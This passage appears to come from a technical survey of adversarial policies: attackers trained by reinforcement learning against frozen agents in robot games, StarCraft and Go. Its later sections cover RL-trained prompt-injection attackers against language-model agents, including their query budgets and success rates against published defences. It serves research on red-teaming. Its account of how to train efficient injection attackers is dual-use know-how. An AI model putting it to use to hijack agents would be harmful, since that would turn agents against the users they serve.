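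The experiment compared attackers that could read the GPT-2 activations they were altering with a control that could not. The control was black-box only in this respect, because both kinds of attacker wrote directly to the activations. No ordinary user could do that, so neither was an adversarial policy in the narrower sense.

### Using the access only in training

An attacker could use the victim's internal state only during training. PPO trains a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), but the finished attacker needs only the actor. If only the critic reads the victim's internal state, the attacker can play without access to it once training ends.

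Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that this doesn't distort the actor's training. Let $h$ be everything the actor has observed so far, and $i$ any extra signal that depends on the true state. The informed critic's values average out to the ordinary ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}\big[Q(h,i,a)\big] = Q(h,a).$$

The policy gradient is therefore the same on average. What can change is the noise. If $G$ is the total reward from this point on, then

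$$\mathbb{E}_{i\mid h}\big[\mathrm{Var}(G\mid h,i)\big] \le \mathrm{Var}(G\mid h).$$

For example, a runner's memory might determine whether it will stumble, in a way the blocker can't detect from outside. If the runner stumbles half the time, an ordinary critic predicts a 50 per cent chance of winning. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, that prediction is off by 0.5 in every episode, whatever the blocker did. A critic that reads the memory can predict each result, so training no longer credits or blames the blocker's actions for results they didn't cause.

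This benefit would probably be smaller in Casper's football game. The victim's activations depend only on a state that the attacker already observes, so they can't reduce the variance on the right of the inequality. The activations could still make the critic easier to train, because it would start with useful features instead of raw pixels.

Ebi and colleagues tested informed critics on 12 tasks without an adversary, running each method 20 times. On the six navigation tasks, their method trained more stably and needed fewer interactions than one with an ordinary critic. But among the other six tasks, the ordinary critic did best on a memory task, and a critic given the full state did poorly on another task, probably because much of that state was irrelevant.

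In a smaller, artificial example, the reward depended almost entirely on two hidden features. Giving the critic those two features as well as the actor's observations raised total reward over training by 16 per cent. Adding a third, irrelevant feature cut the improvement to 12 per cent. The differences are no larger than the spread between runs, but they suggest that an attacker shouldn't give its critic every activation it can get.

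Ebi and colleagues also propose a way to choose signals before training. They record episodes with a random policy, then test whether a signal helps predict the reward beyond what the actor's own observations and actions predict. In the artificial example this took 250 episodes of 25 timesteps, or 6,250 timesteps, which is negligible next to 5 million. The method may work less well for attacks, because a random attacker loses nearly every episode, leaving almost no variation in reward for a signal to predict. Recording games from a partly trained attacker, or against a weaker victim, would provide more variation.

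*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) provides some evidence from hide-and-seek, which two teams learned by playing against each other. When trained with a critic that saw the whole environment, the teams reached a fourth stage of strategy, in which hiders stop seekers from using ramps to climb over walls. They never got past the third stage on the same computing budget when the critic had only partial information. However, the first critic saw the whole playing area, not the opponents' activations, and both teams were learning.

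An unbiased gradient doesn't guarantee efficient training either. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves, under standard computational hardness assumptions, that the basic form of this method can need a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial, even in a class of problems where observations always give some information about the hidden state.

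The attacker may also overfit. When *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) showed the correct answer to the critic of a language model learning mathematics, the model's training reward rose faster, but its results on unseen problems peaked earlier. Overfitting may not matter at first, because an attacker is supposed to specialise in one victim, but it could matter when someone wants to reuse the attacker against a repaired version of that victim.

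### Averaging out the victim's luck

A frozen victim's action probabilities can also reduce noise in training without entering the finished attacker. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, show that PPO's usual advantage estimate is noisy even with a perfect value function, because it depends on which later actions the players happened to sample. They train a critic that gives a value $Q(s,a)$ to every action and then average over the probabilities:

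$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

If a victim has two equally likely replies, one worth 1 to the attacker and the other −1, the usual estimate of the value of the attacker's previous action is 1 or −1, depending on which reply the victim happens to choose. The average over both replies is always 0. An attacker with access to the victim's probabilities could use this average during training and then discard both the critic and the access.

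Across three games small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly, Fan and Farina's method produced agents at least 15 per cent less exploitable than those from tuned alternatives, for about 5 per cent more computation. In the card game Dou Dizhu, it overtook the previous best program with about 40 per cent as many timesteps. These agents learned by self-play, so results against a frozen victim might differ. One of the alternatives in the smaller games also had a critic that saw hidden information, so the improvement over it probably comes from the averaging rather than from access to that information.

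### Weaning an attacker off its access

A third approach trains a white-box attacker first, then trains a black-box attacker to imitate it. This works if the imitator can observe whatever the white-box attacker was reacting to. Otherwise it may learn a poor compromise. For example, suppose a goalkeeper can read the striker's intentions and always dives to the correct side. An imitator that can't read them will dive left half the time and right half the time, even if it would do better by standing in the middle and saving 60 per cent of shots.

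Withdrawing the information gradually may be safer. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes earlier work that randomly hides such signals during training, so the policy learns to act without them.

Nobody seems to have published a test of any of these methods on an adversarial policy with a frozen victim. Casper's 20 football victims would suit such a test. It could compare an attacker in which only the critic reads the victim's activations, another that gradually loses access to them, and the black-box control. The measure would be the total number of timesteps each attacker needs to reach the same score without access.

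No one seems to have independently replicated the football experiment as of 2026. Schott and colleagues describe the method in their 2024 survey but don't retest it. More recent attacks tend to assume less access to the victim. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, give the attacker the victim's observations but no information about its architecture, weights or gradients.

### Repairing victims with white-box attackers

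A developer might also hope that a better-informed attacker is more useful to train against. In the 2023 workshop paper *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman trained simulated robots against attackers that added small disturbances to the robots' actions. They then tested the robots without an attacker, under 64 combinations of altered mass and friction.

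| Training | HalfCheetah reward | Hopper reward |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box attackers | 914 | 645 |
| White-box attackers | 1,019 | 716 |

White-box training did better on both robots, but only one of the four comparisons, the one with black-box training on Hopper, had a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.009). The longer paper by Casper and colleagues repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with PPO instead of the original learning algorithm and found no sign of an advantage over black-box training, though white-box training still beat training without an attacker (p = 0.036). Finding a weakness sooner may therefore help a developer without making each round of retraining more effective.

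### Who has the access

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attacks favour developers, who always have the victim's weights. Outsiders usually don't, and they may have to pay for interactions or be allowed only a limited number. A method that uses inside information to need fewer interactions should therefore help people find flaws before release more than it helps anyone exploit them afterwards. Casper and colleagues also conclude that outside auditors may need white-box access, since a black-box search of the same length could miss weaknesses that the developer would have found.

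This advantage disappears when the weights are public. Anyone can download KataGo, run a copy and read its activations after every move. The copy receives the same board position as the real opponent, so this works during a live game. The method is harder to use against a robot with private sensors, because the attacker has to guess the robot's observations to reproduce its activations. If the victim has memory, the attacker also has to reconstruct everything the victim has observed since the episode began.

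Casper and colleagues cite Tesla as an example of forced openness. They say that the licences on components Tesla had used required it to publish its Autopilot software in 2019, and that this made it easy for a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent to look for flaws. However, a licence that covers source code may not cover trained weights, and nobody can compute the victim's activations without the weights.

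Keeping a victim's weights secret after release will protect it less if attackers turn out to need access only during training. Casper's football attackers were trained with access to the victim's internal state at every timestep and would presumably play much worse without it. An attacker that needed the weights only during training could train with a leaked copy, then play against the deployed victim without seeing its internal state.

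## Estimating the victim from outside, and rewarding exploration

An attacker without the victim's weights can record the victim's games and learn from them to estimate how well the victim is doing, or to predict its next action. These estimates and predictions substitute for the values and activations that a white-box attacker reads directly. The attacker can also explore more deliberately than an ordinary PPO attacker, which finds new behaviour only through random variation in its actions.

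### Counting the victim's losses

Gleave's attackers maximise their own reward. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, also subtract the victim's:

$$J(\theta) = V_a(s) - V_v(s),$$

where $V_a$ and $V_v$ are the total rewards that the attacker and the victim can expect from state $s$. In a zero-sum game $V_v = -V_a$, so $J = 2V_a$ and both objectives have the same best policy. They differ when the two rewards aren't exact opposites, as in StarCraft II, where players also earn rewards along the way. Suppose an attacker can build up its economy, after which each side expects 5 points, or raid the victim, after which it expects 3 and the victim −1. Its own reward favours building, by 5 to 3, while the difference favours raiding, by 4 to 0.

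The attacker has to know the victim's reward at every timestep, but it doesn't need the victim's observations. Because the victim is frozen, its prospects depend only on the state and the attacker's policy. Guo and colleagues therefore train a second value network on what the attacker observes. After each timestep, they move its estimate for the old state towards

$$r_v + \gamma V_v(s'),$$

where $r_v$ is the reward the victim has just received and $s'$ is the new state. If the network rates a position at 0.6, the victim earns nothing, and the next position rates 0.2, the estimate for the first position moves down towards 0.2. The attacker plays these timesteps anyway, so the extra network needs more computation but no extra games.

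Guo and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their update never lowers $J$. The version they run replaces a penalty in the proof with PPO's clipping:

$$L_t = \min(r_t A^a_t,\; c_t A^a_t) - \min(r_t A^v_t,\; c_t A^v_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is again the new probability of the action divided by the old one, $c_t$ is that ratio clipped to stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $A^a_t$ and $A^v_t$ are the attacker's and victim's advantages. The first term is ordinary PPO. The second, as printed, doesn't limit the changes it encourages. If an action helps the victim, the attacker should take it less often. Ordinary PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would stop rewarding the reduction once the probability had fallen by 20 per cent, but this term keeps rewarding it.

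*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) derives a simpler version, which runs ordinary PPO with $r_a - r_v$ as the reward at each timestep. The expected total reward is still the adversary's expected total minus the victim's, and PPO's clipping works as usual.

In StarCraft II, where the theory predicts the largest gain, Guo and colleagues raised the attacker's win rate from 31 per cent with a Gleave-style attack to 98 per cent. Their result in You Shall Not Pass is harder to explain. The runner lost 74 per cent of games to their attacker and 52 per cent to the Gleave-style one. That game has no ties, so it would be zero-sum if only the result counted, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods should then perform equally well. The 22-point gap must come from intermediate rewards, differences in how the algorithms update, tuning or luck.

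### When a tie pays

In the sumo games, the change of objective also changes the value of a tie. Suppose a win earns 1 point and a loss −1, and both players get −1 for a tie. An attacker that maximises its own reward is indifferent between tying and losing. With win rate $w$ and loss rate $l$, its average reward per game is $2w - 1$, while the average difference between the two players' rewards is $2(w - l)$. Bui and colleagues tested attackers with each objective in Sumo Ants, along with an ordinary opponent from Bansal's group. The last two columns apply this simple scoring to their results.

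| Opponent | Wins | Ties | Losses | Own reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 17% | 44% | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Gleave-style attacker | 10% | 31% | 59% | −0.80 | −0.98 |
| Guo-style attacker | 2% | 79% | 19% | −0.96 | −0.34 |

Each attacker does better than the other on the objective it was trained for. But the ordinary opponent does better than either attacker on both measures, so neither attacker came close to a best response. Their low win rates therefore reflect how they were trained at least as much as the victim's robustness.

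Guo and colleagues found that their attacker was jumping out of the ring. This counts as a tie under the rules if the players haven't touched, and the attacker avoided losing in about 88 per cent of games. Hiding the attacker from the victim hardly changed the result, which confirms that the attack relies on the rules and not on what the victim observes. Finding such a loophole is useful, but we would learn little about the victim by counting these ties as successes.

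### Predicting the victim's next action

In 2021, Xian Wu and colleagues trained a network to imitate the victim before training the attacker. According to *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, they then decided when to attack by using a technique for explaining neural networks. At those moments, the attacker tries to make the victim change its action.

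Changing the victim's action doesn't necessarily make it worse. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's own reward corrects for this, because the attacker gains only if the victim loses. In other games, the attacker can collect rewards while changing the victim's actions in ways that don't harm the victim. Guo's objective avoids this problem by measuring the harm directly.

Imitating the victim first can also use up more interactions than it saves. If the imitation takes $M$ timesteps and reduces the attacker's training from $N$ to $N'$, it saves interactions only if

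$$M + N' < N.$$

In an earlier attack that Wang and colleagues mention, imitating the victim took tens of millions of timesteps. Imitation that slow couldn't have saved any timesteps on one of Gleave's 20-million-timestep runs, even if the attacker had then learned instantly. It might still lead to a stronger attacker.

Bui and colleagues avoid the separate stage by training the imitator and the attacker on the same games:

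1. The attacker plays the frozen victim, and the program records the victim's action in each state.
2. A network called the discriminator learns to tell the victim's actions from the imitator's.
3. The imitator updates its weights to fool the discriminator.
4. In each new state, the imitator predicts the victim's action, and the attacker receives this prediction along with its usual observations.
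5. The attacker trains with PPO on the difference between the two rewards.

This could help because the victim's actions provide far more data than the game results do. At 500 timesteps per game, a run of 35 million timesteps contains 35 million examples of how the victim acts but only 70,000 results. The imitator can learn from these examples even while the attacker is losing every game.

The imitator's training data keep changing as the attacker learns to steer the victim into new situations. Bui and colleagues prove that an imitator trained against one attacker stays close to the best possible imitator against another attacker if the two attackers act similarly enough. But their bound contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so it is too loose to determine how much training the imitator needs.

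They also tested an enhanced imitator, which gets an extra reward when the attacker does badly. The table shows each opponent's win rate over 1,000 games.

| | Kick and Defend | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo Humans | Sumo Ants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 28% | 38% | 7% | 39% |
| Gleave-style attacker | 48% | 56% | 22% | 10% |
| Guo-style attacker | 80% | 68% | 36% | 2% |
| With imitator | 85% | 58% | 73% | 2% |
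| With enhanced imitator | 89% | 67% | 72% | 3% |

The large gain is in Sumo Humans, where the imitator doubled the win rate of the Guo-style attacker. The method brought no improvement in You Shall Not Pass. It is unclear why the enhanced imitator does better than the plain one in two of the games. The published pseudocode always executes the victim's real action, so the imitator can lower the attacker's reward only through its predictions. This creates an incentive for predictions that mislead the attacker.

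A second test shows that the attackers do use the predictions. When Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the attackers in Sumo Humans, the two with imitators still won 69 and 66 per cent of games, while the Guo-style attacker fell to 1 per cent. The finished attacker therefore has to run the imitator during real games. (In Kick and Defend every figure is the same before and after hiding the victim, even for the ordinary opponent, so that part of the test may not have worked.)

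The total of 35 million timesteps is the same as for Guo's robot attackers. The imitator therefore adds two networks to train but no timesteps, and the experiment doesn't show that it saves any. Bui and colleagues plot learning curves only for their own two methods, so readers can't tell when either one overtook the other methods.

### A bonus for reaching new states

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* criticises earlier attacks for exploring poorly and proposes a method called Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy (IMAP). It doesn't imitate the victim or use the victim's training reward. The attacker needs to know only whether the victim succeeded. It maximises

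$$J = J_{\text{attack}} + \tau J_{\text{explore}},$$

where $J_{\text{attack}}$ falls as the victim succeeds more often and $\tau$ sets the weight on exploration. One version of the second term is the entropy of the states visited:

$$J_{\text{explore}} = -\sum_s d(s)\ln d(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of its time that the attacker spends in state $s$. The sum is largest when the attacker spreads its time evenly over all states. Taking the derivative gives the bonus for visiting a particular state:

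$$b(s) = -\ln d(s) - 1.$$

The attacker earns −0.3 for a state where it spends half of its time, and 3.6 for one where it spends 1 per cent. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so IMAP estimates $d(s)$ from the distance to nearby states in its records. It treats a state as newer when those nearby states are further away.

The bonus gives the attacker something to learn from before it wins. If any mistake in the exploit that needs ten correct choices in a row ends the episode in a familiar position, a random attacker reaches the position after each correct choice only a third as often as the one before it, so the bonus rises by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, each time. The attacker can learn that four correct choices are better than three long before it has made all ten. If it mastered each choice before moving on to the next, it would need about 30 episodes instead of 59,049 to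 discover the right choices, plus the practice to master them.

If each of the 59,049 sequences led to a different new position, the bonus would reward them all equally and so wouldn't guide the attacker. Something similar can happen with robots. In You Shall Not Pass, each robot's state takes 378 numbers to describe, so a blocker can keep finding new positions by waving its arms.

IMAP therefore lets the user decide which states count. The bonus can reward new states of the attacker, new states of the victim, or a weighted mixture. New victim states are probably more useful for finding a weakness, because they include situations that the victim may not have learned to handle. There are also three other kinds of bonus:

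- Policy coverage compares a state with everything the attacker has visited since training began, instead of only its latest games.
- Risk rewards the attacker for keeping the victim close to a chosen bad state, such as its starting position.
- Divergence rewards the attacker for acting differently from its own earlier policies.

None of these needs a model of the victim, but they do need extra memory or computation. Policy coverage stores past states and searches them for neighbours. Storing all 756 numbers for each of 20 million timesteps would take about 60 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Divergence needs a network that imitates the attacker's past behaviour.

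An attacker that keeps chasing new states may stop short of the best attack. IMAP therefore sets $\tau = 1/(1+\lambda)$, with $\lambda$ starting at 0, and adjusts $\lambda$ after each update:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda - \eta\,(J_{\text{attack,new}} - J_{\text{attack,old}}).$$

With $\eta = 10$, a 10-point fall in the attacker's success rate raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and halves the weight on exploration. Choosing the single number $\eta$ replaces searching over whole schedules for $\tau$.

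IMAP with policy coverage won 84 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass, against 59 per cent for a Gleave-style attacker in the same study, and it also did better in Kick and Defend. The successful blocker in You Shall Not Pass intercepted the runner instead of lying on the ground, which the study calls a natural blocking skill. An attacker that blocks well might beat other runners too, so it is less clear that this one found a weakness in this particular runner. Testing it against other runners would help settle this.

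### Novelty that matters to the victim

Another way to exclude irrelevant novelty is to measure it in terms of the victim's prospects. Gong, Yang and colleagues, in *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies* (2022), start from Guo's method, which already trains a network to estimate the victim's value. They take the 256 numbers in that network's last hidden layer, written $\phi(s)$, and pass them to two further networks. One, $g$, has fixed random weights. The other, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce its output on the states the attacker visits. The bonus is the remaining error:

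$$e(s) = \lVert \hat g(\phi(s)) - g(\phi(s)) \rVert^2.$$

The error is small for states on which $\hat g$ has trained and tends to be large for new ones. If the value network has learned that the position of a blocker's arm makes no difference to the runner, moving the arm should hardly change $\phi(s)$ and should earn only a small bonus. Early in training, however, the victim wins almost every game, so there is little data from which the network can learn what matters, and the method is probably least selective then.

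Gong and colleagues compared Guo's attack with two versions of their own, one that measures novelty in the raw observations and one that uses $\phi(s)$. Each win rate is an average over five random seeds.

| Game | Guo's attack | With raw novelty | With victim-aware novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 76% | 79% | 84% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Sumo Humans | 43% | 44% | 46% |
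| Sumo Ants | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Run to Goal Ants | 3% | 10% | 27% |
| StarCraft II | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The victim-aware version improves on Guo's attack by 7.3 points on average, but more than half of this comes from Run to Goal Ants, a race between two four-legged robots, and without that game the average is 4 points. A large gain there would be expected if exploration helps most when wins are rare. But neither bonus helped in Sumo Ants, where wins are also rare. The attacker could still settle for ties in that game, and the bonus may have been too weak to change that.

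Some of the attacker's success in You Shall Not Pass doesn't depend on what the runner observes. When its view of the blocker was masked, the runner avoided losing in 99 per cent of games against Guo's attacker but in only 40 per cent against Gong's. Gong and colleagues conclude that their attack is harder to defend against. The result also suggests that exploration led to more effective physical blocking, as it did with IMAP.

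*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* excludes Gong's method from its experiments on the grounds that the method requires the victim's value function. Gong and colleagues train their own estimate of that function, but they do need the victim's reward at every timestep, which IMAP's stricter assumptions also rule out.

### Fewer interactions, or only more wins?

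The best evidence for faster learning comes from Gong and colleagues. In StarCraft II, their attacker and Guo's both ended with a 96 per cent win rate, but Gong's reached it sooner. They also report that their win rates levelled off earlier in Kick and Defend and You Shall Not Pass. However, they base this only on the curves and don't state how many timesteps each method needed to reach a given win rate. For the other methods, the main evidence is a higher win rate.

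A higher final win rate implies some saving in timesteps, because the better attacker must have passed the other's final level during training. But the saving could be small. Suppose one attacker reaches 66 per cent after 14 million timesteps and ends at 76 per cent, while another reaches 66 per cent after 15 million and stays there. The first method takes 7 per cent fewer timesteps to reach 66 per cent, and is the only one to reach 76 per cent.

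Stopping training once win rates level off may have saved more than any of these methods. Guo and colleagues trained their robot attackers for 35 million timesteps. Gong and colleagues stopped at 20 million because win rates had levelled off by about 15 million. Ending Guo's runs at 15 million would have shortened them by 57 per cent, although progress sometimes resumes after a long pause, as it did for the Go attackers.

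The two methods weren't tuned equally in the comparison with Guo's attack either. Gong and colleagues took the settings that both methods share, such as the learning rate, from Guo's published code. They then chose the weight on exploration separately for each game, using 1.0 in You Shall Not Pass and Run to Goal Ants and 0.5 elsewhere. The two games with the higher weight show the largest gains. Run to Goal Ants also wasn't among Guo's games, so nobody had tuned the baseline for it. The learning curves don't include any timesteps used to choose the weight. Testing one more weight in all five robot games, with five seeds of 20 million timesteps each, would take 500 million timesteps.

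### The same attack with different results

Several papers have repeated Gleave's attack in You Shall Not Pass as a baseline, and the table compares the win rates they report. The figures for Guo and colleagues come from the victim's losses in a separate test. Gleave and colleagues had only one runner to attack in this game, and the papers that used agents from the same collection presumably attacked the same one.

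| Study | Gleave-style attacker | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 86% (best of five runs) | |
| Guo and colleagues | 52% | 74% |
| Bui and colleagues | 56% | 67% |
| Gong and colleagues | | 76% |
| *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* | 59% | 84% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | 51% | 85% |

Every new method in the table did worse than the original attack's best run. Choosing the best of five runs explains some of this. If win rates are normally distributed, the best of five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For an average of 56 per cent to produce a best of 86, the standard deviation would have to be about 26 points. That is possible if some runs fail completely, but different settings or software could also explain the gap.

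The differences between studies are as large as most of the claimed improvements, so only comparisons within one study are strong evidence. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* relies on a comparison between studies when it dismisses the benefit of Wu's imitation model as marginal. It compares the 60 per cent that Wu and colleagues reported with the 59 per cent that it obtained in its own experiments with a Gleave-style attacker.

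The recent comparisons leave the same doubt. Jiang and colleagues' gain of 34 points depends on their baseline's low win rate, and the ninefold saving in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes from the map where the conventional reward did worst. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plain PPO attackers did well when trained to convergence. A fair test of a new objective or bonus would therefore give plain PPO the same number of runs and the same tuning as the new method, and enough time to converge.

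### Repairing the victim against a stronger attacker

A stronger attacker could reduce a developer's costs, even if it takes just as long to train, if it makes each repair more effective. Guo and colleagues retrained some victims against their own attacker and others against a Gleave-style one, then tested both groups against both attackers. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or tied.

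| Game | Attacker used in retraining | Tested against Guo's attacker | Tested against Gleave-style attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Guo's | 89% | 99% |
| StarCraft II | Gleave-style | 4% | 87% |
| Kick and Defend | Guo's | 68% | 66% |
| Kick and Defend | Gleave-style | 35% | 73% |

In StarCraft II, retraining the victim against the stronger attacker protected it from both, while retraining it against the weaker one left it almost defenceless against Guo's attack. In Kick and Defend, retraining against the stronger attacker still helped, but less.

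Retraining can also make a victim worse at ordinary play. The runner's success rate against an ordinary blocker fell from 55 to 37 per cent when Gong and colleagues retrained it against their attacker. Guo's runner trained on a mixture of adversarial and normal games, and its success rate fell only from 60 to 59 per cent.

Both studies tested the repaired victims only against existing attackers. Counting how many rounds a stronger attacker saves would require repeating the attack after every repair.

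## Attackers trained against language models

An attacker whose victim is a language model, or an agent built on one, can skip much of the training that the robot and Go attackers needed, because it is also a language model and can already write fluent text and follow instructions. But against a well-defended victim, every attempt may fail, leaving the attacker with as little to learn from as a Go player making random moves against KataGo.

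Most of the recent studies concern prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow them instead of its user. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, set this up as reinforcement learning:

1. The attacker reads its goal and the user's task, then writes up to 30 tokens. Each token is one action.
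2. The text goes into an email or file that the victim will come across.
3. The victim works on the user's task.
4. A program checks whether the victim carried out the attacker's goal, and the attacker gets a reward.
5. After a group of eight attempts, the training program updates the attacker's weights.

Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so the attacker only has to learn how the victim reacts to the finished text. As in the robot games, the attacker can influence the victim only by legitimate means. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lets OpenAI's attacker change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and rejects any other change.

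### What an attempt costs

These studies count one complete run of the victim as one query, although the victim evaluates its network for every token it writes. (They describe running the victim on any text as black-box access, not grey-box.) For $N$ attempts, the total cost is roughly

$$C = N\,(n_v c_v + n_j c_j + c_a).$$

Each attempt requires $n_v$ runs of the victim, at a cost of $c_v$ each, and $n_j$ calls to a judge, usually another language model, at $c_j$ each. The last term is the cost of generating the attacker's own text and updating its weights.

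Querying the victim model usually accounts for most of the time and money spent on training an attacker. Chen and colleagues' attacker takes about 1.5 hours to make 260 queries, or about 21 seconds per query, and spends most of that time waiting for the victim's provider to respond. They tested most commercial models on all 949 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, but used only 144 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of the fees.

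Other studies state much larger budgets. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training recipe called RL-Hammer. *Heads of Security* (2026) repeated it with 310 training cases, 40 passes through them and eight attempts per case on each pass, or 99,200 attempts in total. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a new attacker for every victim, using about 19,200 attempts per attacker.

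| Study | Attacker's starting model | Attempts | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heads of Security* | 8 billion parameters | 99,200 | An attacker for many goals |
| *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* | 1.5 billion parameters | About 19,200 | An attacker for one victim |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | At most 260 | An attack on one task with one goal |

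A budget of 260 queries per combination could add up to 246,740 queries and 1,424 GPU-hours across all 949 combinations. The real total is lower, because a run stops early if it finds an attack that also lets the victim finish the user's task. At the other end of the range, 99,200 attempts is slightly more than the 91,800 games that the pass attacker played in Go. An attacker that starts from a pretrained model can therefore still need many training episodes.

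The limit of 19,200 attempts also favours the defended victims. The researchers chose it based on when attackers stopped improving against undefended victims, then used it for every victim. An attacker may need longer against a stronger victim, so some of the measured robustness could come from ending the training too soon.

### Attacks on twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful answers from a model). Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

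Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against four defences. Their attacker makes five attempts per session and receives the victim's output and a score after each one. It has 32 sessions for each test case, or 160 attempts if those sessions include all of the training. They also tried GCG, a white-box method that uses gradients to choose tokens, against one of the defences. The two attacks did about equally well there, at 98 per cent for reinforcement learning and 96 per cent for GCG. In its usual configuration, GCG makes 256,000 queries to find one 20-token text, although each query is much shorter than a full run.

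Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search against the other eight defences. The search repeatedly prompts a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve on earlier attempts, without changing the model's weights. The table shows how often the search succeeded within 800 queries and the median number of queries before its first success.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro as victim | GPT-5 Mini as victim |
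|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 13 queries | 75%, 58 queries |
| Spotlighting (marks the text to trust) | 99%, 14 queries | 47%, 73.5 queries |
| PIGuard (a classifier that flags injections) | 71%, 46 queries | 49%, 82 queries |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 89%, 20 queries | 71%, 110 queries |

The medians exclude failed searches, so they understate how many queries an attacker needs against strong victims. With Spotlighting, 53 per cent of the searches against GPT-5 Mini failed after using all 800 queries. Assuming the median roughly equals the average for successful searches, the attacker needed about 980 queries per success, including those spent on failed searches, compared with about 22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stopping earlier would reduce this number, because most searches made little progress after 100 to 200 queries.

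These results don't show whether reinforcement learning needs fewer queries than search. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They wanted to know whether the defence would fail, not how many queries that would take.

They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of systems for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded on 69 per cent of them, and the best individual on 75 per cent. The competitors had many independent tries, but the search ran only once per scenario, so the comparison probably understates what repeated searches could do.

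### What the attacker gets from pretraining

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{150}$ possible texts of 30 tokens, and a network with random weights would write almost nothing but gibberish. All of these attackers therefore start from a pretrained model, including those whose developers describe them as starting from nothing. Facebook Research writes on its code page for RL-Hammer that the attacker trains "entirely from scratch" and needs no warm-up data, so "from scratch" seems to mean without any example attacks.

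Some attackers also build on existing attacks. Chen and colleagues' attacker adds its 30 tokens to a message that people wrote for the benchmark. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, one such message succeeds in 24 per cent of cases on its own, and the full attack succeeds in 58 per cent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) first trains its attacker to imitate a set of example attacks, then uses reinforcement learning.

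How much training an attacker needs depends on the victim. On AgentDojo's 144 banking combinations, Chen and colleagues' starting model succeeded in 91 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1-nano without any weight updates, by making many attempts and keeping the best. Full training raised this to 98 per cent. Against the more robust GPT-5-nano, the starting model succeeded in 17 per cent, about the same as a search that mutates text at random (16 per cent), and training raised its success rate to 37 per cent.

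Starting with a stronger attacker model may help more than training. Chen and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 7 of 32 cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Nasr's search used a much larger model without training it and succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, after a median of 37 queries. The two tests aren't equivalent, because Chen and colleagues chose the hardest tasks and Nasr's search also reads the victim's output. But the search usually needed fewer than 260 queries, so its higher query limit can't explain most of the gap.

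### When every attempt fails

Most of these attackers learn with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. It makes a group of $K$ attempts at the same task and compares their rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and one attempt in eight succeeds, the successful attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, so the update makes the successful text more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the eight queries.

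*Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. For an attacker that succeeds with probability $s$, the probability of an informative group is

$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K.$$

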